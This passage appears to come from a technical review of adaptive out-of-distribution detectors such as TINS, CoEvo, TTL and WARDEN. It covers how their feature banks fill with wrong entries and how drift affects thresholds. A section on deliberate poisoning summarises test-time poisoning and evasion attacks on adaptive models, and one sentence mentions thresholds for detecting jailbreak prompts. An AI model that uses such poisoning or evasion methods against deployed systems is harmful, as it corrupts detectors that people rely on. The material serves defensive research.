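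In *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that outliers strongly match only a narrow subset of the negative labels, and that some labels happen to match ID images. Their detector, DDE, collects likely outliers and likely ID images from the stream, compares the probability each negative label receives from the two groups, and keeps the labels with the largest difference.

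AdaNeg, which Zhang and Zhang introduced in 2024, keeps all the words and adds images. When an image's NegLabel score is clearly low or high, AdaNeg stores the image's feature as an example of the negative label or class it matches best. It then compares later images with the stored ones and combines the result with NegLabel's score. AdaNeg lowered the average missed-outlier rate to 18.92%.

AdaNeg still depends on a fixed list of words. Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, criticise this because outliers can fall outside any such list. Their detector, also called TTL, needs no negative words. It gives each class a second phrase that starts out the same as the original, such as "a photo of a dog", and adjusts the embeddings of its first four words so that the phrase matches likely outliers. The pseudo-labels come from MCM, using the two-group threshold rule of Li and colleagues.

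Some of these pseudo-outliers are ID images, so TTL splits the pseudo-outliers into two groups again and trains the phrases to match the more outlier-like group and differ from the other. It stores up to 2,048 of the resulting text features, with priority given to those least similar to any class name, and lowers the score of images that resemble them.

TTL reduced MCM's missed-outlier rate from 42.77% to 12.46%, or to 18.40% without the second split. On iNaturalist, the words closest to the learned embeddings included "plants" and "wildflowers", but also "selfies" and "investments". When Ye and colleagues stopped the updates after 1,280 test images, TTL missed 14.21% of outliers. On this benchmark, a detector fitted to a short sample of the stream and then frozen would therefore do almost as well as one that keeps updating.

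TTL can also make a weak detector worse. On OpenOOD's near outliers for ImageNet, it raised MCM's missed-outlier rate from 84.17% to 89.44% and lowered its AUROC from 69.22% to 56.30%. When Ye and colleagues started TTL from FA, a stronger detector that learns its phrases from ID training images, TTL lowered the missed-outlier rate from 69.21% to 56.53%.

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoEvo, which updates words and images together. If an image looks like an outlier, CoEvo expands the negative labels with the five vocabulary words most similar to the image. If the image looks ID, CoEvo adds the five least similar words instead. It also stores the image under its best-matching label. Text has 80% of the weight in the preliminary score that guides these updates, while stored images have 80% in the final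 score.

Tang and colleagues report that CoEvo misses 21.77% of outliers when only the words change, 17.41% when only the images change, and 10.22% when both do. The 45.98% reduction in their abstract compares that last figure with AdaNeg's 18.92%. CoEvo's rule for adding words excludes only those already among the negative labels, so if it mistook an unusual photograph of a dog for an outlier, it could wrongly add "puppy".

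Hu, Peng and colleagues (May 2026) argue in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* that a class name is a poor substitute for images of the class. CLIP's text and image features occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Their detector uses the text features of the class names and negative labels as initial prototypes, then moves them towards matching test images. It updates the class prototypes only when NegLabel's score is at least 0.95, and the outlier prototypes only when the score is at most 0.05.

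This detector missed 12.79% of outliers on average. It uses NegLabel's fixed score to choose which images to learn from, so a badly placed prototype can't cause it to choose more wrong images. The updates shrink as more are made, so the prototypes may be slow to adapt if the outliers change late.

Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between text features and the best visual prototypes. The bound depends on the part of each text feature that lies outside the space spanned by the image features. CLIP's features here have 512 dimensions, so 512 linearly independent image features span the whole space and make the bound zero. The improvement over AdaNeg is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

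### Keeping ID images out of the negative bank

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed their detector, TINS, to address three problems with adding negative examples at test time: difficult ID images can enter the bank of negatives, scores fall as the bank grows, and outliers change over time.

TINS starts with 2,000 negative words and, for each class, a prototype that is the mean CLIP feature of 16 training images. It treats an image that scores below 0.3 as a possible outlier and learns a text feature for it. To do this, it adds an invented word to the phrase "a photo of" and adjusts the word's embedding over 30 training steps so that the phrase matches the image. TINS stores the phrase's feature in a bank, then scores the image again.

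A difficult photograph of a dog may also score below 0.3. A phrase that matched it would lower its score further, along with the scores of similar dogs. TINS therefore trains the text feature $t$ to match the image feature $z$ while staying away from the class prototypes $\mu_c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1-\cos(t,z) + \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

The penalty is less specific than it looks because it averages over all $C$ classes. If all the vectors have length one and $m$ is the mean of the prototypes, the loss is a constant minus $t^\top(z-\lambda m)$. With $\lambda=0.3$, the ideal text feature points along $z-0.3m$, which is the image's feature minus part of what ID images have in common. For the difficult dog photograph, a text feature in this direction could still match other dogs.

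A separate filter in TINS discards the text feature if it is at least as similar to any class's prototype as that class's name is. This should exclude phrases that match typical dogs, but a phrase learned from an unusual dog could be far enough from the average dog to pass. Adding the penalty lowered the average missed-outlier rate from 9.87% to 6.68%. Yang and colleagues don't test the filter separately.

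### Keeping scores stable as the bank grows

In NegLabel's formula, every new negative example increases the denominator and so lowers the score. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to every negative example, and we ignore the other class names. With 10,000 negative examples, the score is $1/(1+10{,}000\,e^{-10})$, or 0.69. With 20,000, it is 0.52. A fixed threshold would therefore reject more ID images as the bank grew. The ranking can also get worse, because an outlier that arrives early may score higher than an ID image that arrives late.

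TINS replaces the sum over negative examples with their average multiplied by the number of classes, so the size of the bank has no effect by itself. It also shuffles the negative examples, divides them into $G$ groups and averages the groups' scores:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{P}{P+A_g}.$$

Here $P$ is the sum of the terms for the class names, and $A_g$ is the rescaled average for group $g$. Jiang and colleagues had already used groups in NegLabel to limit the effect of chance matches between ID images and negative labels.

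Shuffling matters because the learned examples could otherwise end up together in one group. Suppose an outlier matches them so well that $A_g$ is $100P$ in that group and close to zero in the other four. Its score is then 0.80, and TINS would probably accept it. If shuffling spreads the same total evenly, $A_g$ is $20P$ in every group and the score is 0.05. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total, a more even split never raises the score. This also holds for ID images, so the split improves detection only if ID images match the negative examples weakly.

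The next table shows how much each part of TINS contributes, using the average over the same four outlier datasets.

| Version | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| New examples added without any remedy | 44.32% |
| Grouped average | 24.00% |
| Grouped average and shuffling | 9.87% |
| Grouped average, shuffling and penalty | 6.68% |
| All parts, including the buffer described below | 6.72% |

Without any fixes, learning from the stream was much worse than using NegLabel's fixed list, which missed 25.40% of OOD inputs. Most of the improvement came from changing how the score combines the negative examples, while keeping them away from the ID classes had a smaller effect.

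### Following new kinds of outlier

The bank holds up to 2,000 learned text features. When it is full, TINS keeps those with the lowest average similarity to the class prototypes. Early outliers could therefore keep out new kinds of outliers that appear later, as in OODD's priority queue.

TINS therefore moves features that are removed from the bank, or not admitted to it, into a buffer that doesn't affect the scores. When the buffer reaches its limit of 2,000 features, TINS combines the half least similar to the ID data with the bank and draws a new bank of 2,000 at random from these 3,000. Each old entry has a two-thirds chance of being kept, so fewer than one in ten would remain after six draws.

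Yang and colleagues tested the buffer by presenting the four outlier datasets one after another, in four different orders, without resetting the bank. The buffer lowered the average missed-outlier rate from 14.11% to 9.60%. When textures came last, after iNaturalist, SUN and Places, the buffer lowered the rate for textures from 37.18% to 22.84%. That was still well above the roughly 10% that TINS missed when textures came first.

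### Benchmark results

The next table compares the reported missed-outlier rates of detectors that use the same CLIP network, with ImageNet as ID data. InterNeg, another 2026 detector, also learns text features from the stream but doesn't penalise similarity to the ID classes.

| Detector | SUN | Average of four datasets | Near outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel (fixed) | 20.53% | 25.40% | 69.45% |
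| AdaNeg | 9.50% | 18.92% | 67.51% |
| InterNeg | 6.78% | 14.04% | 65.43% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 5.00% | 12.79% | 52.86% |
| TTL | 7.18% | 12.46% | 89.44% |
| CoEvo | 4.42% | 10.22% | 64.64% |
| TINS | 3.84% | 6.72% | 57.88% |

TINS has the lowest average, but it and InterNeg use 16 labelled training images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet, whereas the other detectors need only words. Yang and colleagues found little gain beyond four images per class. They chose the threshold of 0.3 and the penalty weight using the same four outlier datasets, although other values gave similar results.

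Near outliers remain difficult for every detector in the table. The best detector, from Hu and colleagues, still misses more than half of them. Descriptions of negative examples help less when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a known class.

Learning a phrase for each possible outlier also takes time. On one graphics processor, TINS handled 263 images per second without training steps and 105 with 40 steps per possible outlier. The training needed about 2 gigabytes of extra memory.

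### When outliers are rare

Yang and colleagues also varied the proportion of outliers. They kept 10,000 SUN images as outliers and used between 200 and 500,000 ImageNet training images as ID inputs.

| ID inputs to outliers | Outliers missed by TINS |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 2.25% |
| 1 to 10 | 2.18% |
| 1 to 5 | 2.13% |
| 1 to 1 | 2.47% |
| 5 to 1 | 2.65% |
| 10 to 1 | 3.48% |
| 50 to 1 | 12.22% |

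The rate barely changes until ID inputs greatly outnumber outliers, then rises sharply. Wrong entries in the bank are a likely cause. Suppose every outlier and 2% of ID images score below 0.3. With 10,000 ID images and 10,000 outliers, the candidates for the bank would be 200 ID images and all 10,000 outliers. With 500,000 ID images and the same outliers, a ratio of 50 to 1, half the candidates would be ID images. The filter should remove some of them, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many entries were wrong.

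TINS still did better than InterNeg, which missed 15.66% at 50 to 1, and Yang and colleagues report that it beat NegLabel at every ratio. Adaptation can therefore help when only 2% of inputs are outliers. But this stream contained 10,000 outliers, all scenes from one dataset, so TINS had many similar examples to learn from. DynProto did worse than NegLabel in a stream with only 100 outliers among 50,000 ID inputs. The two tests use different detectors and outliers, so they don't show whether the share of outliers or their number matters more.

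Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with CoEvo. With equal numbers of ID inputs and SUN outliers, they reported rates of 5.27% for CoEvo and 21.55% for NegLabel. With 10,000 ID inputs and 100 outliers, the rates were 14.77% and 19.69%, so CoEvo's lead fell from about 16 points to about 5.

However, these rates may not measure missed outliers. In a single run with 100 outliers, the share missed must be a whole percentage, which 14.77% isn't. In the reverse test, with 100 ID images and 10,000 outliers, the results for all five detectors are whole percentages. This suggests the figures are false-alarm rates at 95% outlier detection, the other meaning of FPR95, although Tang and colleagues define the metric as the share of outliers accepted. If so, CoEvo's results in the benchmark table may not be comparable with the others.

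The order of arrival also matters when outliers come in bursts. TINS missed 3.55% of outliers when all the ID images came first, compared with 6.72% in a mixed stream. This is encouraging for settings where the first outlier arrives late. However, the ID images in this test were all scored before any outliers entered the bank, so the result doesn't show how many ID images TINS would reject after a burst.

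The 50-to-1 stream would also produce many false alarms. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, TINS would wrongly flag 25,000 ID inputs and catch about 8,800 outliers. Roughly three in four alarms would be false, compared with one in twenty if the stream had equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers. An operator would probably want a threshold that rejects far fewer ID inputs, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many outliers TINS would miss there.

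## How a bank fills with wrong entries, by accident or attack

Several of the detectors described so far did worse as outliers became rarer, probably in part because of wrong entries in their banks. Suppose a detector keeps a bank of likely outliers and adds the 10% of inputs in each batch that look least like the training data, rounded up. A batch of 64 inputs then adds seven entries, and if all 64 are ID, all seven entries are wrong. A better score wouldn't prevent this, because the detector has to store seven inputs whatever they are.

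Many batches contain no outliers when outliers are rare. If outliers make up 1% of a stream and arrive independently, 53% of batches contain none, and the average batch contains 0.64. Even a detector that always ranked outliers first would store an average of 0.64 outliers and 6.36 ID inputs per batch, so about 91% of its entries would be wrong.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which Vishnu Bindu Balachandran published in July 2026, describes a second way for errors to build up. A wrong entry makes similar ID inputs look more like outliers, so the detector is more likely to store those inputs too. The paper models how a bank's impurity, the share of its entries that are wrong, changes as a result.

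### The impurity formula

Let the bank hold $n$ entries, of which $m$ are wrong, so that its impurity is $\rho = m/n$. The next batch adds $s$ entries, of which $w$ are wrong. The new impurity is $\rho' = (m+w)/(n+s)$, and the change is

$$\rho' - \rho = \frac{nw - ms}{n(n+s)} = \frac{s}{n+s}\left(\frac{w}{s} - \rho\right).$$

Each batch therefore moves the impurity towards the share of wrong entries in that batch, and the steps get smaller as the bank grows. If a bank of 93 true outliers takes in seven ID inputs from one batch, its impurity rises from 0 to 7%. After 14 such batches (896 inputs processed), more than half of its entries are wrong.

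To predict where this ends, Balachandran assumes that the expected share of wrong entries in a batch depends on the bank only through its impurity, and that the relation is a straight line:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w}{s}\right] = a + b\rho.$$

Here $a$ is the error rate of a clean bank, and $b$ measures how strongly existing impurity breeds further errors. On average, the impurity stops changing when $a + b\rho = \rho$, which gives

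$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

The impurity settles at this level if $b$ is below 1 and $a$ is below $1-b$. Otherwise the share of correct entries shrinks to zero. The proof treats the bank as a generalized Pólya urn. In the classic version, someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early draws influence later ones.

With $b=0.947$, the average slope in Balachandran's experiments, an error rate of 2% with a clean bank leads to an impurity of 38%, and an error rate of 5.3% leads to 100%. Without feedback, the impurities would be 2% and 5.3%. The prediction is sensitive to $b$ when $b$ is close to 1. Across the 96 experimental settings, the slope ranged from 0.929 to 0.959, which gives predicted impurities from 28% to 49% when $a=0.02$.

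Balachandran also considers an S-shaped relation instead of the straight line. The impurity can then have two stable levels and jump from one to the other when the contamination rate crosses a critical value. Moving the rate back to that value would not undo the jump. The experiments don't test this, because they keep the contamination rate constant within each run.

### The 96-setting experiment

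Each of Balachandran's 96 settings combined an encoder, its ID data and a source of outliers. The encoders were image classifiers trained on CIFAR, general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP, a text model and a document model. The streams contained 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% outliers, which arrived either independently or in bursts. Five random seeds for each combination gave 3,840 runs per detector. The base detector was nearest-neighbour distance.

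Two detectors in the comparison were "ungated", meaning they stored a fixed share of every batch, however weak the evidence. One added the most outlier-like inputs to an outlier dictionary, and the other the most ID-like inputs to an ID bank.

In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, the outlier dictionary lowered AUROC by an average of 16.3 points compared with the same detector without adaptation. More than 90% of its entries were ID inputs. With 1% outliers in bursts, it lowered AUROC in all 96 settings, by up to 41 points. Balachandran repeated the experiment with five new seeds. The average loss was 11.4 points, 93% of the entries were ID inputs, and 84% of the runs did worse than the detector without adaptation. The repeat used the same 96 settings, so it shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of random streams, but not that it holds on new data.

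The ID bank lost only 2.6 points, and 2.8 in the repeat. It is easier to fill correctly when outliers are rare, because nearly everything it could store is ID.

The outlier dictionary's false-alarm rate fell towards zero because it flagged almost nothing, so an operator who only counted alarms might mistake this failure for good performance.

Balachandran also varied the share of each batch that the detectors stored, using 12 settings and bursty streams with 1% or 5% outliers.

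| Share stored | AUROC lost, outlier dictionary | Runs harmed, outlier dictionary | AUROC lost, ID bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 points | 61% | −0.1 points |
| 10% | 15.1 points | 79% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 28.6 points | 92% | 1.0 points |
| 30% | 30.7 points | 92% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 36.7 points | 99% | 1.9 points |

Storing fewer inputs from each batch reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If the bank stores 5% of a 64-input batch, rounded up to four entries, at least 84% of those entries would still be wrong on average at 1% contamination.

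### Filling or feedback?

The evidence that errors lead to further errors comes from the slope $b$, not from an impurity above 90%, which the fixed share can produce alone. Balachandran grouped 4.3 million stored inputs by the bank's impurity at the time and fitted a line to the groups' error rates. The fit was almost perfect, with $a=0.048$ and $b=0.947$.

However, a slope close to 1 can appear without any feedback. Suppose that stored entries never affect later scores, and that 20% of new entries are wrong in one stream and 90% in another. The two banks will also be 20% and 90% wrong, so plotting the error rate of new entries against impurity for both streams together gives a slope of exactly 1. In the real ID bank, the pooled slope was 1.006, which should lead to complete poisoning according to the formula, yet at 1% contamination the bank's impurity stayed close to zero.

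Balachandran accepts that the pooled slope reflects the fixed-share rule rather than a property of the encoders, and gives separate fits for each contamination rate. The table adds the impurity the formula predicts from each fit. The last column gives the lowest possible average impurity for a detector that stores seven inputs from each batch of 64 and always ranks outliers first, assuming outliers arrive independently.

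| Outliers in the stream | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted impurity | Lowest possible impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% | 91% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% | 55% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% | 0% |

At 1% contamination, the bank fills with ID inputs mostly without feedback, which raises the predicted impurity only from 94% to 97%. The formula also implies that strong feedback works slowly. If a full bank replaces a random 7% of its entries per batch, its expected distance from the final impurity halves in about 10 batches when $b=0.03$ and about 190 when $b=0.947$. In the bursty streams with 1% outliers, the dictionary passed 90% impurity within a few batches, which fits direct filling with ID inputs much better than a gradual build-up through feedback.

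At 5% and 10%, the predicted impurity is far above the minimum, so feedback may matter more. But bursts also raise the minimum. If every burst filled whole batches at 10% contamination, nine batches in ten would contain no outliers, and at least 90% of the entries would be wrong even without feedback. Bursts can also make $b$ look larger than it is. During a burst, the bank becomes cleaner and the next batch is likely to contain outliers too, so fewer new entries are wrong. The opposite happens between bursts, so impurity and new errors rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

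Testing a detector that stores the same fixed share of inputs but ranks them by a score that doesn't change would distinguish between the two explanations. Balachandran's comparison doesn't include such a detector.

With the average values of $a$ and $b$ for each of the four encoder families, the formula predicts complete poisoning only for the document family, although Balachandran writes that it does so in every setting. The predicted impurity is about 85% for text and for trained image classifiers, and 87% for general-purpose image encoders.

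The paper also reports that the predicted critical contamination rate, the lowest rate at which the bank's long-run impurity reaches one half, matched the observed one in all 96 settings. Impurity was highest at 1%, the lowest rate tested, and the observed critical rate was also about 1%. Because the match is at the edge of the tested range and the allowed error was about a factor of three, it is little evidence of a sharp threshold.

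### How closely the tested detectors match AdaODD and OODD

Balachandran calls the ID bank "AdaODD-style" and the outlier dictionary "OODD-style", and states that both rules store a fixed share of each batch, but neither AdaODD nor OODD does this in its published algorithm.

| Detector | What it stores | Score used for storing | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested ID bank | Fixed share, most ID-like | Uses the changing bank | Oldest entries |
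| Tested outlier dictionary | Fixed share, most outlier-like | Uses the changing bank | Oldest entries |
| AdaODD | Inputs beyond a score margin, on either side | Uses the changing bank | Nothing |
| OODD | Lowest-scoring inputs so far | Uses a fixed ID dictionary | Highest-scoring entry |

AdaODD does not have to store outliers from every batch. Zhang and colleagues describe a threshold that initially accepts 95% of ID inputs, so without a margin, AdaODD would store about three of 64 ID inputs as outliers. A wider margin would reduce this number. If real outliers are rare, most of the inputs it stores as outliers could still be ID, and these errors could lead to more because later scores depend on the growing bank.

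The effect on AdaODD's scores could be smaller than in the tested dictionary, since AdaODD averages over many neighbours and most of its bank consists of training features. The tested ID bank can't confirm this because it stores no outliers, so its mild losses come from a different kind of error. The impurity formula extends to detectors that store a varying number of inputs, provided that $a$ and $b$ are averages weighted by that number. Both would have to be measured for AdaODD before the formula could be used to predict its behaviour.

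OODD, as Yang and colleagues describe it, has no feedback of this kind. The queue's contents set the cut-off for entry, but the score compared with that cut-off comes only from the fixed ID dictionary, so a wrong entry doesn't make similar ID inputs more likely to enter. The queue can still fill with ID inputs if it has far more places than the stream has outliers.

A longer stream helps OODD but not the tested dictionary. A million inputs at 1% contamination include 10,000 outliers. Suppose half of these score lower than 99.9% of ID inputs. The queue, which holds 2,048 entries on ImageNet, is then filled from about 5,000 outliers and 990 ID inputs. If the two groups' scores mix evenly, only about a sixth of the queue is ID. A dictionary that stores seven inputs from every batch and drops the oldest would still consist of at least 91% ID inputs. OODD loses its advantage for near outliers,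 because few of them score lower than the most unusual ID inputs.

DynProto may be the published method most similar to the tested dictionary. Its threshold labels part of every batch as outliers, even when every input is in-distribution, and its score depends on its stored entries. It did worse than a fixed detector when outliers were rarest.

### WARDEN: comparing inputs with a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, decides what to store by comparing each input with a fixed sample of ID inputs, called the reserve. The contents of the bank play no part in this decision. For each batch of $K$ inputs, WARDEN

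1. scores every input with the base detector, which never changes,
2. computes the p-value $p = (1+r)/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the size of the reserve and $r$ is the number of reserve inputs that look at least as much like outliers,
3. converts this into an e-value, $e = 0.1\,p^{-0.9}$, which is large when the input is extreme,
4. finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ highest e-values are all at least $K/(\delta k)$, and stores those $k$ inputs.

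The last step is e-BH, a statistical procedure by Wang and Ramdas. It keeps the expected share of wrong entries in each batch at or below $\delta$, even if the inputs are related to one another. If no $k$ satisfies the condition, WARDEN stores nothing, so it would probably store none of the 64 ID inputs in the opening example.

The experiments used $K=64$, $\delta=0.1$ and a reserve of 1,500 inputs. With these values, an input that looks more extreme than the entire reserve has an e-value of 72. Storing one input requires an e-value of 640, and storing eight requires 80 each. WARDEN therefore can't store anything unless at least nine inputs in the same batch are extreme.

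### What WARDEN guarantees

A bank can still fill with wrong entries when their expected share in each batch is limited. Suppose a stream contains only ID inputs, and a rule stores one input from a randomly chosen tenth of the batches. The expected share of wrong entries per batch is 10%, counting batches that store nothing as zero, but every entry in the bank is wrong.

Balachandran therefore proves a limit on how many ID inputs WARDEN stores by mistake. With these settings and a randomly drawn reserve, there is a 95% chance that the average will be at most 0.62 per batch. The limit holds for any contamination rate, arrival order and bank state.

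The share of wrong entries this allows depends on how many true outliers WARDEN stores. Even if it stored every outlier, 0.62 errors per batch would make 49% of the entries wrong at 1% contamination and 9% at 10% contamination. The guarantee is weakest at low contamination, where the tested dictionary failed most badly. In practice WARDEN did much better than the guarantee, with no more than 11.1% of its entries wrong in 4,800 runs.

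Balachandran attributes this to breaking the link between the bank and the decision to store. However, a fixed score doesn't prevent the error in the opening example if the rule still requires seven entries. WARDEN also requires strong evidence before it stores anything, and at 1% contamination, where $b$ is only 0.03, this requirement probably matters more than the fixed score.

The proof assumes that the reserve and the incoming ID inputs are exchangeable, roughly that they could have come from the same random draw. Balachandran took the reserve from held-out ID test data, so the assumption held in the experiments. A deployed system may have only its old training data. If ID inputs have changed since then, more of them will look extreme and enter the bank. Drift causes a similar problem for detection thresholds, which the next section covers.

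### Safe storage without better detection

WARDEN ranks inputs by the base detector's score, so its AUROC equals the base detector's. Only a second test uses the bank, flagging inputs that resemble stored outliers. The two tests split the allowed 10% false-alarm rate equally.

Balachandran compared WARDEN with versions that stored the same inputs but didn't use the bank for decisions. The second test raised the average share of outliers caught from 62.3% to 62.6%, and the median gain was zero. A version that gave the whole false-alarm allowance to the base detector caught a median of 11 percentage points more outliers than WARDEN, but its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 9.9% compared with 5.7%.

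In these experiments, a fixed detector without a bank was simpler than a protected bank and at least as useful. Balachandran draws the same conclusion about ranking and calls adaptation the wrong tool for improving it on these features.

That conclusion may not apply generally. The experiments first whitened the features, rescaling them so that the training data varies equally in every direction. Yang and colleagues didn't whiten theirs, and OODD more than halved the share of far outliers missed on CIFAR-100. The difference could come from whitening, the admission rule or the share of outliers, which was probably larger in OODD's test. Testing OODD's original rule on Balachandran's streams would help settle this.

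### Deliberate poisoning

Anyone who can send inputs to an adaptive system may be able to corrupt it with carefully chosen ones. Most research on this threat, called test-time poisoning, has been on classifiers that update their weights rather than on outlier detectors.

In an early study, *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), Cong, He and colleagues attacked four adaptation methods, including Tent, with inputs prepared on a substitute model. Ten poisoned inputs lowered one method's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. None of the four defences they tried was effective.

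Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier work gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. Some attackers could read the model's current weights or see other users' inputs, and others could send all their poisoned inputs before normal use began. The attacker in their study can do none of this but knows the model's original weights. The table shows error rates on other users' inputs from CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. For each method, it gives the result of the most damaging of the seven attacks they tried with poisoned inputs spread evenly through the stream.

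| Method | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.81% | Not affected |
| Tent | 19.72% | 73.86% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 45.20% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 19.12% |

Tent trains on every input it receives, and under attack it did much worse than the network without adaptation. CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time, lost less than three percentage points and still did far better than the network without adaptation. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier studies suggested, but its robustness clearly depends on the method. The defences they find promising are ignoring uncertain inputs, using altered copies of each input, averaging the weights, and occasionally restoring some of the original weights.

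An attack can also go unnoticed in average error rates. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that makes the model misclassify only inputs carrying a particular mark. The model's other predictions look normal, so checking accuracy on ordinary inputs would probably not reveal the attack.

These results don't apply directly to feature banks, which have no weights to corrupt and whose entries an operator can delete. But the attacker still gains influence in the same way, by sending inputs the system will learn from.

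### How far WARDEN protects against an attacker

Balachandran proves that WARDEN's limits on stored ID inputs and on false alarms also hold against an attacker who knows the code, the reserve and the full history. The attacker may choose the number, timing and features of the outliers. The limits still hold because they concern only genuine ID inputs, which WARDEN compares with a reserve that the attacker can't change. Balachandran traces the general approach to Kloft and Laskov, who in 2012 bounded how far an attacker could shift an online anomaly detector without causing too many false alarms.

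The proof doesn't cover an attacker who alters other users' ID inputs or tampers with the reserve. It also requires a fixed base detector, so it doesn't apply to methods that update the network's weights.

Only genuine ID inputs are defined as wrong entries, so anything an attacker plants counts as a correctly stored outlier. If an attacker planted entries that resemble a rare subgroup of a known class, the limit on false alarms would still hold for ID inputs as a whole, but many of the permitted false alarms could fall on that subgroup.

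Balachandran tested the guarantee with an attack that makes outliers harder to recognise by moving each outlier's feature part of the way towards the nearest ID feature in the reserve. The test used 12 settings and bursty streams with 5% or 10% outliers.

| Distance moved | Outliers caught by WARDEN | Highest impurity, WARDEN | Impurity, ungated dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
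| 25% | 21.6% | 0% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 0% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 0% | 92.3% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0% | 92.8% |

WARDEN's average false-alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, so both guarantees held. But the attacker still hid outliers by moving them a quarter of the way, which cut detection by almost two-thirds. The bank stayed clean largely because the disguised outliers no longer looked extreme enough to enter it, and neither did the ID inputs.

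This makes the attack mainly a test of evasion, to which a fixed detector is also vulnerable. It gives little evidence of how much damage an attacker can do by poisoning a bank, because 91% of the ungated dictionary's entries were already wrong before the attack began, and that share could hardly rise. The attack also changes features directly, whereas a real attacker would have to find images or documents that produce those features. Balachandran lists attacks optimised on the inputs themselves, like those of Su and colleagues, as untested.

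## Keeping error rates under control when the stream drifts

A detector can rank inputs almost perfectly and still raise too many false alarms. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, outlier scores are normally distributed with mean −4 and the same standard deviation, and the detector flags every score below −1.28. The AUROC is 99.8% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. If a new camera then lowers every score by 0.42, the AUROC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 19%.

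As with AUTO and OODD, the missed-outlier rate wouldn't show this change, because its threshold comes from labelled test data. A deployed detector has to fix its threshold in advance or estimate it from an unlabelled stream.

### Why old thresholds fail

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran set fixed thresholds on training data to flag 10% of ID inputs, but they flagged an average of 19.4% on test data. The actual rate was 1.3 to 2.2 times the intended rate, depending on the type of encoder. Thresholds set on held-out test data flagged 10.0%.

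The features varied more widely in the test data than in the training data, so correcting only for a shift in their average did nothing. Correcting both the average and the variance closed about 75% of the gap when the correction used test inputs known to be in-distribution, but only about 38% when it had to be estimated from the stream.

This gap may come more from reusing the training data than from drift. Balachandran used the training data to whiten the features, and the nearest-neighbour score also compares inputs with training features. Both steps make training inputs look more typical than new inputs from the same source. Balachandran assumes that only the training data is available at deployment, but a developer can usually set aside some ID data before training and use it to choose the threshold. This would probably remove much of the gap on datasets such as CIFAR, whose training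 and test images come from the same collection. It wouldn't help with changes after deployment.

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold gives each known class a different false-alarm rate, so even an ordinary change in the mix of classes can change the overall rate. If a detector flags 2% of cats and 18% of dogs, its overall false-alarm rate is 10% when the two are equally common and 14.8% when four in five animals are dogs. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same concern about detectors of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. A threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may flag a very different share of real users' prompts.

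### Setting the threshold from the stream

Balachandran's remedy is CDC, short for "certified decontaminated calibration". It sets the threshold from recent unlabelled inputs and makes no attempt to sort them into ID inputs and outliers. It needs a reserve of old training scores, a window of $n$ recent scores and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$. With the settings in the paper, CDC

1. counts the $k$ inputs in the window that score above the reserve's median, and estimates the contamination rate as $\hat\pi = 1 - 2k/n$,
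2. adds a margin for chance, which gives an upper estimate $\pi_{\text{up}} = \hat\pi + 2\sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2n)}$, limited to the range from 0 to 1,
3. places the threshold so that a share $\alpha(1-\pi_{\text{up}}) - \varepsilon_n$ of the window falls below it, where $\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2n)} + 1/n$ is a second margin,
4. applies this threshold to the next batch, then refreshes the window.

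The first step works because, if nothing has changed, half of all ID inputs should score above the old median, while outliers should mostly score below it. So a shortage of high scores suggests contamination. The constant $\eta$ sets how often the margins may fail.

For example, suppose a window of 4,000 inputs contains 200 outliers, all below the old median, with $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\eta = 0.05$. In the last column, drift has lowered the share of ID inputs above the old median from 50% to 46%.

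| Quantity | No drift | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs above the old median | 1,900 | 1,748 |
| Estimated contamination | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| Upper estimate | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| Share of the window flagged | 6.9% | 6.1% |

With drift, CDC overestimates the contamination and becomes more cautious. It flags about 246 of the 4,000 inputs. The false-alarm rate on the 3,800 ID inputs would be only 6.5% if none of the flagged inputs were outliers, and about 1.2% if they included all 200 outliers.

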